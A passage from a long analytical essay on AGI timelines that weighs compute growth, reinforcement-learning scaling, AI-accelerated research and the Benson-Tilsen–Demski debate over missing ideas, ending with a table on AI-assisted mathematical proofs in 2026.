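The model includes only chips. If better algorithms kept tripling what a given amount of compute can do each year, effective growth would fall from 9x to 4.7x, and the annual probability would fall to 70% of its former level instead of 40%. That 70% is probably too high, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. 80,000 Hours estimates that progress that used to take two years will take three to five if only compute growth slows, and five to seven if growth in the research workforce also slows dramatically. Those ranges correspond to 40–67% and 29–40% of the former speed, so the model's 40% is a reasonable middle figure.

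The slowdown would also take time to show, because companies need a while to learn how to use the chips they have just bought. One commenter on Nesov's post expects that if compute growth slows sharply by 2029, progress won't be obviously slower until 2031 or 2032. Starting the slowdown in October 2031 raises the ten-year probability from 46% to 52%.

Another commenter on the same post pointed out an error in the other direction. Chips have improved because manufacturers spent more on research every year, and most of the future increase in that spending would have to come from AI. If spending on AI chips levels off, the 30% annual improvement might fade, and growth would move towards the last row of the table. Nesov replied that the price of compute has fallen for decades, although nobody could say in advance what would keep it falling.

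The most important assumption is that the chance of AGI tracks compute. If Benson-Tilsen is right that the field lacks essential ideas, more compute helps mainly by allowing more experiments, and the annual probability wouldn't necessarily fall after 2030. The model would also fail if AI did much of the research itself, because the supply of researchers would then grow with the supply of chips.

### A millionfold for one more step

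Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, argues that the newer methods of improving AI are reaching their limits sooner than the supply of chips is. *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) starts from two graphs that OpenAI published with o1, showing the model's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition. Letting o1 reason for 100 times as long raised its accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. A later OpenAI graph roughly confirms this, showing a rise from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase. Ord has full training curves only for this one test, from one company, but comparisons of o1, o3 and GPT-5 on other tests fit the same pattern.

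He then compares this with pretraining, where each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 multiplied compute by about 100. Earlier studies suggest that matching the gain from one such step takes about 1,000 times as much reasoning. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many tenfold increases as reasoning does, so the same gain would take 1,000,000 times as much reinforcement learning.

When reinforcement learning used only 1% as much compute as pretraining, developers could get the gains from a tenfold increase by adding only about 9% to total training compute. Once the two are equal, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the total by 5.5, and further increases raise the total nearly in proportion. A millionfold increase over the training of xAI's Grok 4 would take a million data centres as large as the one that held its 200,000 chips, and five years of the world's electricity. In the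 later version of the essay, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord allows for "another jump or two" before further gains require large increases in total compute. Since reinforcement learning now takes up most training compute, that point has probably passed.

Companies can still let models reason for longer, but they pay for that every time someone uses the model. Thirty times as much reasoning makes each answer thirty times as expensive. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord asks whether the growth in METR's time horizons has depended on spending more and more on each task.

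Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined METR's data and found that, for tasks at each model's 50% time horizon, the cost of using the AI relative to a person has not increased from one leading model to the next. When Redwood capped spending on each task at one thirty-second of what a person would cost, the horizon still doubled about every three months. This is strong evidence against the idea that rising costs explain the growth in time horizons, at least for METR's kind of task.

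Ord's millionfold figure also assumes that reinforcement learning gets no more efficient. If its efficiency improved tenfold every two years, as it has for AI models in general, and compute grew 3x a year, a millionfold increase in effective compute would take about six years. The hundredfold increase that produces the same gain in pretraining would take two. Reinforcement learning would then be about three times slower, which is a serious disadvantage but far from a prohibitive one. Nobody outside the companies knows whether its efficiency is improving that fast.

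Results since the essay have been better than it would suggest. In August 2025, Todd forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had effectively solved even the hardest tier. Larger pretraining runs and better practice environments may explain part of this, so it doesn't refute Ord's exchange rates, but it does show that they are a poor guide to the field's overall pace.

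*AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* (2025) takes the argument too far. It uses Ord's electricity figure to call further scaling "physically impossible" and puts the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 below 0.1%. The figure applies to a single method at a fixed efficiency, so it cannot support a probability that low. The essay has other arguments, about how slowly AI learns, but its claim that no language model had produced a correct new idea in any academic field is hard to maintain after the mathematical results of 2026.

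*The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026) states Ord's position more carefully. He argues that steady gains have come from exponential growth in inputs, which cannot go on forever and may have masked basic faults in how the models learn. One participant replied with OpenAI's argument that the models' value grows exponentially along with their cost. That may sustain investment for longer, but it doesn't speed up deliveries of ASML's machines.

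### Pauses, laws and Taiwan

People may also slow AI down on purpose. OpenAI disclosed in August 2026 that it had stopped part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, and in September it announced a pause in training its most capable models until it had better safeguards. Short pauses at one company hardly change a timeline, especially if competitors carry on. A long industry-wide pause would matter more, although chip factories would presumably keep running, so companies would restart with more compute than they had when they stopped. 80,000 Hours ranks regulation among the biggest reasons to expect slower progress, but doubts that even a severe crackdown would stop AI permanently, because the military and economic advantages are so large.

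A war over Taiwan would probably destroy most of TSMC's factories and cut off the supply of AI chips. Work could continue for a while on chips already in data centres, and new factories in the United States might restore supply within a couple of years. In February 2025, forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a 25% chance of an invasion before 2030.

Forecasts should account for these risks separately, because past trends in AI contain no information about them. Adding a 25% chance of a shock that starts now and stops all progress for three years to the model with the 2029 slowdown lowers the chance of AGI by October 2029 from 27% to 20%. The chance within ten years falls only from 46% to 44%, because most of the lost progress still happens later in the decade. The risk of a temporary shock is therefore a stronger reason to doubt a forecast of AGI by 2029 than one for 2036. A treaty or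 law that held for decades would affect both forecasts.

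## Estimate how much AI speeds up AI research

AI could make up for slower growth in compute by doing part of the research. If compute growth falls from 3x to 1.56x a year, progress in the simple model above drops to about 40% of its present pace. AI would then have to make progress about 2.5 times faster to cancel the slowdown. Many people with short timelines expect a much larger speedup. 80,000 Hours thinks that a feedback loop, in which AI improves AI, could fit three to five years of progress into less than one year, roughly the progress from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra. If a normal year of progress brings a 10% chance of AGI, a year with three to five times as much would bring a 27–41% chance.

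To speed up AI research, AI only needs the skills of that research, which have much in common with coding and mathematics, where AI is already strongest. Once AI does much of the research, people can use the faster research to fix its other weaknesses. In his debate with Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Demski credits *AI 2027* with persuading him of this. He argues that language models can lag behind people in many ways and still be on course for superintelligence if they keep improving at the abilities that speed up research. So a list of AI's weaknesses doesn't refute a short timeline unless AI research depends on one of them.

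### When the loop sustains itself

People usually call this loop recursive self-improvement, but some use the term for any feedback at all and others only for research without humans. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) instead uses "self-sustaining acceleration", which means that AI keeps speeding up its own progress even if the number of researchers and chips stays the same. Full automation of research would not guarantee this, because progress can still slow down if each improvement is much harder to find than the last. That is a reason to doubt the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 claim that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion.

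The nine economists start from a model of innovation that Charles Jones published in 1995. Let *A* be algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a given level of performance takes half as much training compute. Let *R* be research effort, which combines human researchers, AI researchers and experiments. The growth rate of *A* is then

*R*^λ / *A*^β

where λ sets how much extra effort helps and β sets how fast ideas get harder to find. If *R* stays constant and β is above zero, growth slows as *A* rises. Economists have found this in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, which have needed ever more research to keep growing at a steady rate.

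AI adds a loop to the model, because higher efficiency produces more capable models and more capable models add to research effort. Acceleration sustains itself if

(λ/β) × (gain in research effort per 1% gain in capability) × (gain in capability per 1% gain in efficiency) > 1

with both gains in per cent. The ratio λ/β is the return to research, or the percentage by which efficiency eventually rises when research effort rises by 1%. When the product is above 1, the extra research that each improvement makes possible more than offsets the greater difficulty of the next one.

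For example, if λ and β both equal 1, the growth rate is *R*/*A*. If efficiency doubles and research effort stays the same, the next doubling takes twice as long. If the better models raise research effort by half, the next doubling still takes a third longer than the last, so progress slows even though AI is helping. If they raise it 2.2-fold with every doubling, each doubling takes 9% less time than the last. If the first doubling took six months, an unlimited number of doublings would fit into five and a half years.

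No real process could do that, because something would run short and the product would fall below 1. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. For example, if training requires two processes and AI improves only one, the other soon accounts for nearly all the cost. Some improvements also have a low ceiling. A program that already gets half of a chip's possible performance can become at most twice as fast.

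### The part of research that isn't coding

Forecasters often express AI's contribution as uplift, the factor by which AI tools multiply the speed of a kind of work. The AI Futures Project estimates that coders at AI companies are about twice as productive with AI as without it, and that on the present trend this coding uplift will reach 20x in 2028. But software engineers also spend time deciding what to build, coordinating with colleagues and understanding huge code bases. If coding is half of research work and becomes 10 times as fast, a year's work takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 years, so the overall uplift is 1/0.55, or about 1.8x. If coding becomes 20 times as fast, the overall uplift is about 1.9x, and even infinitely fast coding would only double the speed of research.

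If AI speeds up a share *f* of the work by a factor *s*, the whole becomes 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*) times as fast, a formula known in computer engineering as Amdahl's law.

| Share of research that AI speeds up | Overall uplift at 10x | Overall uplift at 20x | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8x | 1.9x | 2x |
| 80% | 3.6x | 4.2x | 5x |
| 95% | 6.9x | 10.3x | 20x |

Raising AI's speedup from 10x to 20x on half of research work makes research only 5% faster overall, while extending a 10x speedup from 50% to 80% of the work makes it nearly twice as fast. A forecast of coding uplift is therefore little use for predicting research speed without an estimate of how much other work AI can do. The AI Futures Project expects 20x coding uplift to noticeably accelerate AI progress. If coding is only half of research, progress would still speed up, but not by enough to offset the coming slowdown in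 compute growth.

Anthropic has already run into this limit. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, its models write code faster than people can review it, so review has become the constraint.

The speedup could exceed this ceiling in two ways. AI could take over more of the remaining work, such as reviewing code and choosing experiments. When Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of its staff, Claude Mythos Preview beat the humans 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the 2025 models. Researchers could also change how they work. Amdahl's law assumes that they need the same mix of coding and thinking as before, but if writing code took almost no effort, they could build and test twenty ideas instead of working out which one is best. This could save a lot of effort, judging by the public contest to speed up the training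 of a small language model. The Decoder reports that two of the contest's most active contributors told METR they had spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work.

If extra coding can replace thinking as easily as economists' standard (Cobb–Douglas) formula assumes, making half of the work 20x faster speeds up research by √20, or about 4.5x. The speedup is about 1.9x if coding can't replace thinking at all, and nobody has measured which figure is closer to the truth.

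### The queue for chips

Trying twenty ideas instead of one also takes more compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 10% of its research and development compute in 2024 for the final training of its models, and 90% for experiments and other runs that did not go directly into a product. If AI agents thought of ten times as many experiments, those experiments would have to share the same chips.

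A company's budget gives a rough idea of how much this matters. If the company spends its money sensibly, a 1% increase in an input raises research effort by about 1% times that input's share of spending. By another estimate, researchers' pay is about a third of the cost of developing a model. With that share, doubling the work of the staff multiplies research effort by 2¹ᐟ³, or 1.26. A 20x uplift in coding, which makes the staff 1.9 times as productive, would raise research effort by only 24%. The shares have probably changed since 2024, and the rule is less reliable for large changes than for small ones. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure directly how well research labour can substitute for experimental compute, but their results were inconclusive.

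Small experiments use less compute, but they may miss the improvements that matter most. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better pretraining algorithms have raised efficiency by about 2.5x a year for the largest models and only 1.5x for small ones. If new algorithms mostly help at large scale, AI researchers could invent them faster than anyone gets the chips to use them. But researchers may have found such algorithms because their compute was growing, and might look for other kinds if it stopped growing.

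Better models also bring in more revenue, which companies spend on more chips. This second feedback loop makes self-sustaining acceleration easier to reach, and it is clearly operating inside individual companies. But chip factories and power stations take years to build, so the loop does little to produce several years of progress in one.

### Measurements inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic published a prototype index of how much of its AI research its Claude models do. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index uses a scale devised by Epoch AI, from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). At AL4 the AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic rated its work by examining Slack messages and other internal records. Claude led less than 1% of the work in February and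 26% in August. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, where AI at least collaborates with people, and none was at AL5.

Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company acknowledges the risk of having AI judge AI's work and the lack of a standard method. Even if the ratings are right, they don't measure how much AI speeds up research. If the 26% took people no time and nothing else changed, research would be 1.35 times as fast. If AI also doubled the speed of the 64% on which it collaborates, research would be 2.4 times as fast. The share can also rise without any time saved, since staff may give Claude jobs they wouldn't otherwise have done.

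OpenAI has claimed that its most powerful internal model can do the work of a research intern, which it defines as handling well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days, under human direction. But OpenAI's agents still fail more than half of its research tasks that take two to eight hours, and Naam estimates that they succeed 80% of the time only on tasks that take minutes. The agents may save a lot of time where failures are easy to spot, but someone has to check every result, which is part of the work that faster coding doesn't speed up.

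Research spending on agents has grown fast. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's use of coding agents rises from almost nothing in February to about $600 a day in late August. The climb is steep from late July, when he guesses staff got access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra. At the $150 an hour that METR assumed for contributors to the training contest, $600 buys four hours of a person's time. OpenAI clearly finds the agents useful, although the chart doesn't show what they produced. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking the share of research spending that goes to capital instead of labour, because benchmarks may not reflect how much research AI is doing.

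Scores on benchmarks of research skill have risen. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites CORE-Bench, in which a model must reproduce the results of a published paper using the paper's code and data. AI systems went from about 20% in 2024 to nearly the maximum score fifteen months later. But reproducing a finding is much easier than deciding what to investigate. Cunningham and colleagues cite one study in which reviewers rated AI-generated research ideas highly, and another, by Trehan and Chopra, in which four attempts at autonomous research exposed weaknesses in taste and execution.

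Surveys of staff give larger numbers. Anthropic's engineers reported a 4x uplift with Mythos Preview, and according to 80,000 Hours, the company's survey results rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. In a METR survey of technical workers, answers ranged from 1.4x to 2x. But people are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up. METR's controlled experiment in early 2025 found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers less productive. METR (2026) reviewed the staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and objected to the sample size, the framing and the coarseness of the questions. It concluded that the results were little evidence about the overall risk. It also criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

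The best check on all these figures is whether AI is improving faster. METR found that the pace of improvement on Anthropic's internal index nearly doubled. A large speedup from AI could explain this, but so could more compute, more staff or an unusually slow earlier period. The Epoch index shows a smaller change. Even OpenAI's version of it has risen only 17% faster than Epoch's own average since late 2024. A steady pace is hard to reconcile with AI having already made research as a whole several times faster, though AI may still be contributing, since progress might have slowed without it.

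### How close the loop is to sustaining itself

Cunningham and colleagues quantify their condition, using the Epoch index to measure capability. They take algorithmic efficiency to have tripled each year while research effort also tripled, which makes the return to research about 1. With a return of 1, the next tripling of efficiency needs three times the research effort. Tripling efficiency adds about seven points to the index, so to meet the condition, those seven points have to make research three times as productive. Each point, which is about the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, therefore has to make research roughly 15% more productive.

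To estimate the actual gain, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. When the older model came out, studies had not clearly shown any uplift in engineering. If uplift has since reached the 4x that Anthropic's engineers reported, each point brought a 9% gain. For the loop to be self-sustaining, those 16 points would need to have made research roughly ten times as productive. They consider even 4x very likely an overestimate, so they conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining.

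The conclusion depends heavily on uncertain inputs. If coding is half of research work, a 4x uplift in coding is only a 1.6x uplift in research, which makes the feedback loop much weaker. But one recent estimate puts algorithmic improvement of all kinds at 10x a year instead of 3x, which would more than double the return to research if research effort still only tripled.

| Efficiency growth per year | Research uplift over the 16 points | Strength of the loop (self-sustaining above 1) |
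|---|---|---|
| 3x | 4x | 0.56 |
| 3x | 1.6x | 0.19 |
| 10x | 4x | 1.18 |
| 10x | 1.6x | 0.40 |

Only one row passes the threshold, and it combines the highest estimate of progress with a survey result the economists distrust. Research effort may also be growing faster than 3x. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If effort has grown faster and progress has not, the return to research is lower than the economists assumed.

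The gain per point is probably rising, though, and an average over 16 points would hide this. Anthropic's survey figure rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, or about eight points at Epoch's rate of 14 points a year. If we take that rise at face value as research uplift, the gain is about 15% a point, right at the threshold. If coding is half of research, the gain is between 4% and 5% a point. In a note for METR (2026), two of the economics paper's authors call their calibration "very loose" and do not rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

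Early gains may also be the easiest. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. The robot quickly takes the low-hanging fruit, so its first day's picking is a poor guide to the whole harvest. A company that has just given its agents a large codebase may get a burst of improvements that it cannot repeat until it has a better model.

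Forecasters have been cautious about large accelerations. In a METR study in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent forecasting record) gave 8%. They answered before coding agents became really useful in 2026, so they might now give higher figures. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI able to build its own successor without help would exist by the end of 2028. His forecast is compatible with theirs, since an AI could build its successor by itself and still take as long as people do.

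A probability of about 20% for a large acceleration before 2030 seems reasonable, and it would add substantially to the chance of AGI in those years. Anyone whose 80% confidence in AGI within ten years depends on that acceleration would have to think it much more likely than 20%, and the measurements so far don't support that.

### Faster work and rare ideas

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen accepts that AI can speed up the research that leads towards AGI, but thinks a speedup of much more than a factor of two is unlikely. In his view, people with ten times as much free time don't have essential ideas ten times as often, because these ideas take deep familiarity with a problem and a long struggle, and most researchers never have such an idea. He also believes that OpenAI and similar companies aren't looking for these ideas, so making those companies three times as fast at other work would bring AGI no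 closer.

Demski replies that if AI takes over the laborious parts of research, engineers will have more time to think creatively and will find out sooner whether an idea works. The more research they automate, the better they will see which missing abilities still hold it back. He expects researchers to develop, at an increasing pace, new training methods as important as human feedback or reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. He also doubts that a feedback loop within five years needs the sort of creativity Benson-Tilsen has in mind.

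They could both be right about different kinds of idea. In 80,000 Hours' account, a new driver of progress has appeared every year or two, while advances as fundamental as deep learning or the transformer (the network design behind language models) come about once in ten years. Suppose that fundamental advances arrive at random at that average rate, and that AI multiplies the rate for the four years to October 2030:

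| Speed-up in finding fundamental ideas | Chance of at least one by October 2030 | Chance of at least three |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 0.8% |
| 2x | 55% | 5% |
| 5x | 86% | 32% |

The number of missing ideas matters as much as the speed of research. If AGI needs one more fundamental idea, even a modest speed-up makes a short timeline plausible. If it needs three, doubling the speed leaves the chance at 5%, close to the less than 4% that Benson-Tilsen gives for the companies' present work. The table's speed-up covers only the search for fundamental ideas, which surveys of coders don't measure.

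Cunningham and colleagues similarly allow that AI agents might become excellent at raising benchmark scores and reducing the compute that algorithms need, but stay poor at finding the breakthroughs that would let models learn efficiently in new settings. Progress would then speed up in coding, mathematics and other work that a program can check, and much less elsewhere. But an agent that tests huge numbers of small changes might also happen to find a much better way for models to learn, which would speed up progress in other areas too.

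People can check Demski's prediction as the research happens. ChatGPT popularised training on human feedback, and o1 did the same for reasoning 22 months later. If AI has doubled the speed at which companies find such methods, the next ones should be about 11 months apart. Benson-Tilsen would probably still not count these methods as the ideas he means.

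## Test the claim that language models lack the core of intelligence

Faster research brings AGI closer only if it finds whatever current methods lack. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen thinks they lack several essential ideas about how intelligence works, and he argues for a wide spread of dates in five steps:

1. General intelligence probably requires several algorithmic ideas.
2. A computer doesn't contain those ideas by default, just as a pile of steel doesn't happen to be a bridge. Before looking at any evidence, we should therefore think AGI is probably a long way off.
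3. We have no strong evidence that people already possess all or most of the ideas.
4. So we know little about when AGI will come, although today's AI is some reason to lean towards earlier dates.
5. Someone who knows little should spread their probability over many dates, which gives a long timeline.

Benson-Tilsen's main reason for the first step is how evolution produced human intelligence. Evolution varied many features of brains at once, over a vast number of generations, and tested each brain over a whole life. Natural selection can favour a genetic change that slightly alters how a brain learns, even if the benefit appears only after 20 years. AI training mostly rewards performance on single, much shorter tasks, and researchers choose their methods largely from small trial runs. Benson-Tilsen expects people to reach AGI about a million times faster than evolution produced human intelligence.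 Until then, he expects AI to be lopsided, very skilled at whatever short, easily scored training can teach.

Abram Demski accepts the first step, though he thinks the ideas are easier to find. He objects that the second step doesn't show that AGI is far away, because the same reasoning would put a town's first bridge in the distant future even if the town were full of people trying to build one. Benson-Tilsen replies that builders do make a bridge more likely, but nobody can predict that they will finish within a few years unless they know what a first bridge requires and have seen its main parts work.

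### How many ideas are missing

Demski is right that the date doesn't follow from the need for ideas alone. It depends on how many are missing and how fast people find them. Benson-Tilsen's earlier essay, *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, suggests modelling this with Erlang distributions, which describe how long one waits for a given number of random events. At the rate assumed above, one fundamental idea every ten years, the chance of at least *k* ideas within *t* years is

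1 − e⁻ᵐ × (1 + *m* + *m*²/2! + … + *m*ᵏ⁻¹/(*k* − 1)!), where *m* = *t*/10.

| Missing fundamental ideas | Chance of finding them all within ten years | Years until the chance reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 7 |
| 2 | 26% | 17 |
| 3 | 8% | 27 |
| 4 | 2% | 37 |
| 5 | 0.4% | 47 |
| Unknown, with 1 to 5 equally likely | 20% | 26 |

The last row is a simple version of Benson-Tilsen's uninformed view. It produces a wide spread, with the probability of AGI reaching 80% only after 47 years, but that probability is already 20% within ten years. Not knowing how many ideas are missing is therefore a good reason to doubt an estimate of 80%, but it does little to support an estimate as low as 1%.

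To get from this row to an 80% chance of AGI within ten years, one would have to be 75% sure that no fundamental idea is missing and that engineers will finish the work in that time. If AI doubles the rate of discovery, the required confidence falls to 67%. The third step therefore matters most, because a confident short timeline needs strong evidence that current methods already contain the fundamental ideas.

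### Originating an idea and copying one

Benson-Tilsen distinguishes between originating an idea and copying it. People originate an idea when they think of it themselves, even if somebody else had it first, and copy it when they take it from someone else. Young children mostly originate. They work out for themselves what a chair is, then attach the word "chair" to the concept. He thinks language models mostly copy, because they learn from text by people who already had the concepts. In *Views on when AGI comes*, he describes a model's concepts as fixed and partial. The model can combine them in new ways, but it can't reshape them to fit a new situation.

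He thinks people overlook this because they judge models as they would judge a person. Someone who talks sensibly about category theory, a very abstract branch of mathematics, can usually also recognise its structures in an unfamiliar setting and work out what would change if one property were different. A model can produce the same sentences without having these abilities. Demski had similarly noticed that the models he used were excellent interactive textbooks on category theory but made basic mistakes when he asked for something slightly outside the textbooks.

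When a language model does something impressive, people rightly conclude that it is more intelligent than they expected. They should also conclude that the task needed less intelligence than they thought, which Benson-Tilsen calls the missing update. Suppose someone gives a program a 10% chance of having the core of general intelligence, and believes that a program with that core is 20 times as likely to converse fluently as one without it. If the program then converses fluently, the probability rises to 69%. But if they learn that fluent programs often fail at simple unfamiliar problems, and lower the ratio from 20 to two, the same conversation raises the probability from 10% to only 18%.

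Demski acknowledges that he expected fluent conversation to come with much more understanding. But he compares today's models to the first aeroplanes, which used the right principle but were crude because they were early. He also worries that critics will keep redefining creativity as whatever AI can't yet do, which would make the claim impossible to test.

Benson-Tilsen also argues that models can't learn from text how to make discoveries, because people rarely write down how they make them. Mathematicians publish a finished proof and leave out the false starts, the combinations they briefly tried, and the habits of judgement they used to decide when to stop. A few, such as George Pólya and Jacques Hadamard, wrote about their own thinking, but introspection reveals only a small part of what a mind does.

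This objection is strong against pretraining but weaker against reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, where the model learns from its own attempts and can pick up ways of searching that no person has recorded. It is still unclear whether habits learned on such tasks also help with ideas that no program can check.

### What follows from what people already know

Demski replies to the argument about copying that a model could go far beyond its teachers without much originality. He borrows the term "deductive closure" for everything that follows logically from some combination of existing human knowledge. The "inductive closure" adds the general patterns one could infer from that knowledge, then whatever follows from those patterns, and so on. No current model comes close to either, but he thinks an AI that reached even the deductive closure would be dangerous and would answer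 questions requiring expertise better than any human expert.

But a closure can include things that are almost impossible to find. Every theorem follows from the axioms, so the deductive closure already includes all the theorems that mathematicians have failed to prove for centuries. A program that listed every valid proof in order of length would eventually reach each of them, but for most interesting theorems this would take far longer than the age of the universe.

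A new definition can turn a hopelessly long proof into a manageable one, though it doesn't make anything provable that wasn't provable before. So a model that approaches the deductive closure must either form useful concepts or search for proofs fast enough to do without them. Demski thinks that if training keeps making models better at proving theorems, they will at some point have to invent new concepts as they reason. Benson-Tilsen doubts that this sort of training would ever produce them.

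Demski and Benson-Tilsen also disagree about what past progress shows. Demski compares AI to water rising exponentially behind a dam, so an overflow soon would not be surprising. Benson-Tilsen answers that the water rose so fast because another dam upstream had been opened, meaning that models improved by absorbing the huge stock of human writing, which they can do only once. If he is right, progress should slow wherever people have not already written down the answer. Progress on unsolved problems is therefore better evidence for Demski's view than another high exam score.

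### Learning language from a child's share of words

People also learn from far less data. A large model from 2025 trains on about 40 trillion tokens, or roughly 30 trillion words. A child has heard roughly 100 million words by the early teens, about 300,000 times fewer. Benson-Tilsen sees this gap as a sign that the models lack whatever lets people learn a concept from a few examples.

Demski changed his mind about this after reading about the BabyLM Challenge, a contest that began in 2023. Contestants train a language model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller category, and the organisers test its grammar and its understanding of language. The text includes children's books and transcribed speech. Contestants may change the network's design and go through the text many times. According to Demski, such models have reached the level of GPT-2 with about as much language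 as a person hears. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 40 gigabytes of web text, or about seven billion words, which is roughly 70 times the contest's 100-million-word limit.

Benson-Tilsen wasn't impressed, since GPT-2 is far worse than the models they were discussing. Demski replied that the contestants had tiny budgets and that a larger effort might reach GPT-4's level. He would not have expected models to reach even GPT-2's level on so little text if they could not form human-like concepts at all. He also noted that larger models generally need less data to learn the same thing, so some of the inefficiency may disappear with size.

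A later round of the contest, in 2024, gave him some support. The organisers found that entries trained with more compute tended to score better, though all entries had the same data limit. This suggests that developers can partly make up for scarce data with more compute. But the contest mostly tests knowledge of language, and no entry has come close to GPT-4 in mathematics or science. BabyLM is good evidence that ordinary language models waste a lot of data, but it doesn't show that they can learn difficult ideas as efficiently as people do.

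The comparison with children also exaggerates the gap somewhat. Children see and touch the things that people talk about, and they are born with brains that evolution has shaped for learning. A fair comparison would count some of this as data, although nobody knows how much.

Benson-Tilsen made a prediction that could settle part of the dispute. He thought language models trained on 300 times less data probably wouldn't match those of mid-2025 within the next few years. He later wrote that he should perhaps have said 1,000 or 3,000 times less, and that the amount of data he had in mind was ten times as many books as a well-read person reads by age 40.

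These versions involve very different amounts of text. Compared with 40 trillion tokens, 300 times less is about 130 billion, and 3,000 times less is about 13 billion. If a well-read person has read 2,000 books of 100,000 words each, ten times as many books contain about 2.7 billion tokens, which is 15,000 times less. A company short of text might get down to 130 billion tokens through ordinary improvements, but getting down to 2.7 billion would be much stronger evidence against his theory.

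### Working out a fact that no document contains

The other experiment Demski cites comes from *Connecting the Dots* (2024), by Johannes Treutlein and colleagues. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 extra training on collections of facts that each revealed very little. In one of the five tasks, every training document gave the distance between a known city and the same mystery city, which was identified only by a number. After training, the model could say that the mystery city was Paris and answer further questions about it, without seeing the distances again or reasoning in writing.

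In another task, the researchers trained a model on inputs and outputs of an unnamed function, and the model could then write code for the function. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, but both were unreliable when the hidden structure was complicated. Some of the same researchers later found a similar effect in how models describe themselves. After training on examples of risky choices that did not state the pattern, a model described itself as risk-seeking.

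Demski thinks this shows a little creativity, because the model produced explicit knowledge that its training data did not state. Benson-Tilsen answers that the model already had the relevant concepts, such as Paris, before it was given any distances, and only learned which label belonged to which concept. A child forming the concept of a chair has no such set of existing concepts to choose from.

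Benson-Tilsen has the better reading of this experiment. Choosing Paris from known cities is a real inference, but much easier than inventing the idea of a city. The function task is somewhat closer to what Demski needs, since a model can combine familiar operations into a function it may never have seen. A harder test would involve a hidden structure that people have no name for, and would measure whether the model could describe it and use it in an unrelated problem.

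### LeCun's case for learning from the world

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, also thinks language models won't lead to human-level AI. He argues that text contains too little information about the world. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry roughly two million bytes a second, so the child has taken in about 10¹⁴ bytes through sight. A very large language model is trained on about the same amount of text, which would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read.

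LeCun wants AI to learn a "world model" from video and other sensory data. The model would predict what happens next in abstract terms, because a video can continue in too many ways for a system to predict every pixel. When a car approaches a red light, the model would only need to predict that the car will stop. The AI could then plan by predicting the results of possible actions and using those predictions to choose one.

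The comparison of bytes is weaker than it looks, because most of what reaches the eye is nearly identical to what reached it a moment before, and people blind from birth learn to reason well with far less sensory data. LeCun's argument is most convincing for robots and other systems that act in the physical world. It is a weaker objection to short timelines if AI can automate AI research first, because most of that research is done on computers.

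LeCun's view also implies that one big advance might be enough, while Benson-Tilsen distrusts any claim that AI needs only one more thing. *Views on when AGI comes* gives the example of self-play, in which a program improves by playing against itself. Self-play has produced superhuman board game players, but children's play is much richer than two copies of a program playing Go. Similarly, a first working world model might be a long way from the general ability LeCun has in mind.

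### The mathematics of 2026

When Benson-Tilsen and Demski debated in 2025, neither had good examples of AI solving important open problems. Now there are several. The Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems that each carry a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute, asks whether the equations for flowing fluids can break down. In September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that they can. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a fluid that starts at rest and, under a smooth external force, speeds up without limit in a finite time.

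In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, determines how far the number of primes can differ from the usual estimate. Few people expected a proof so soon. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, superforecasters had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another of the Clay problems by the end of the year. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann Hypothesis might come in 2050.

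| Result | State of checking in late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes with an external force (OpenAI, September) | OpenAI has published a computer-checkable proof, and mathematicians believe it is correct |
| More than 700 results on many problems (OpenAI, October) | Many have computer-checkable proofs, and OpenAI warns that the others may contain errors |
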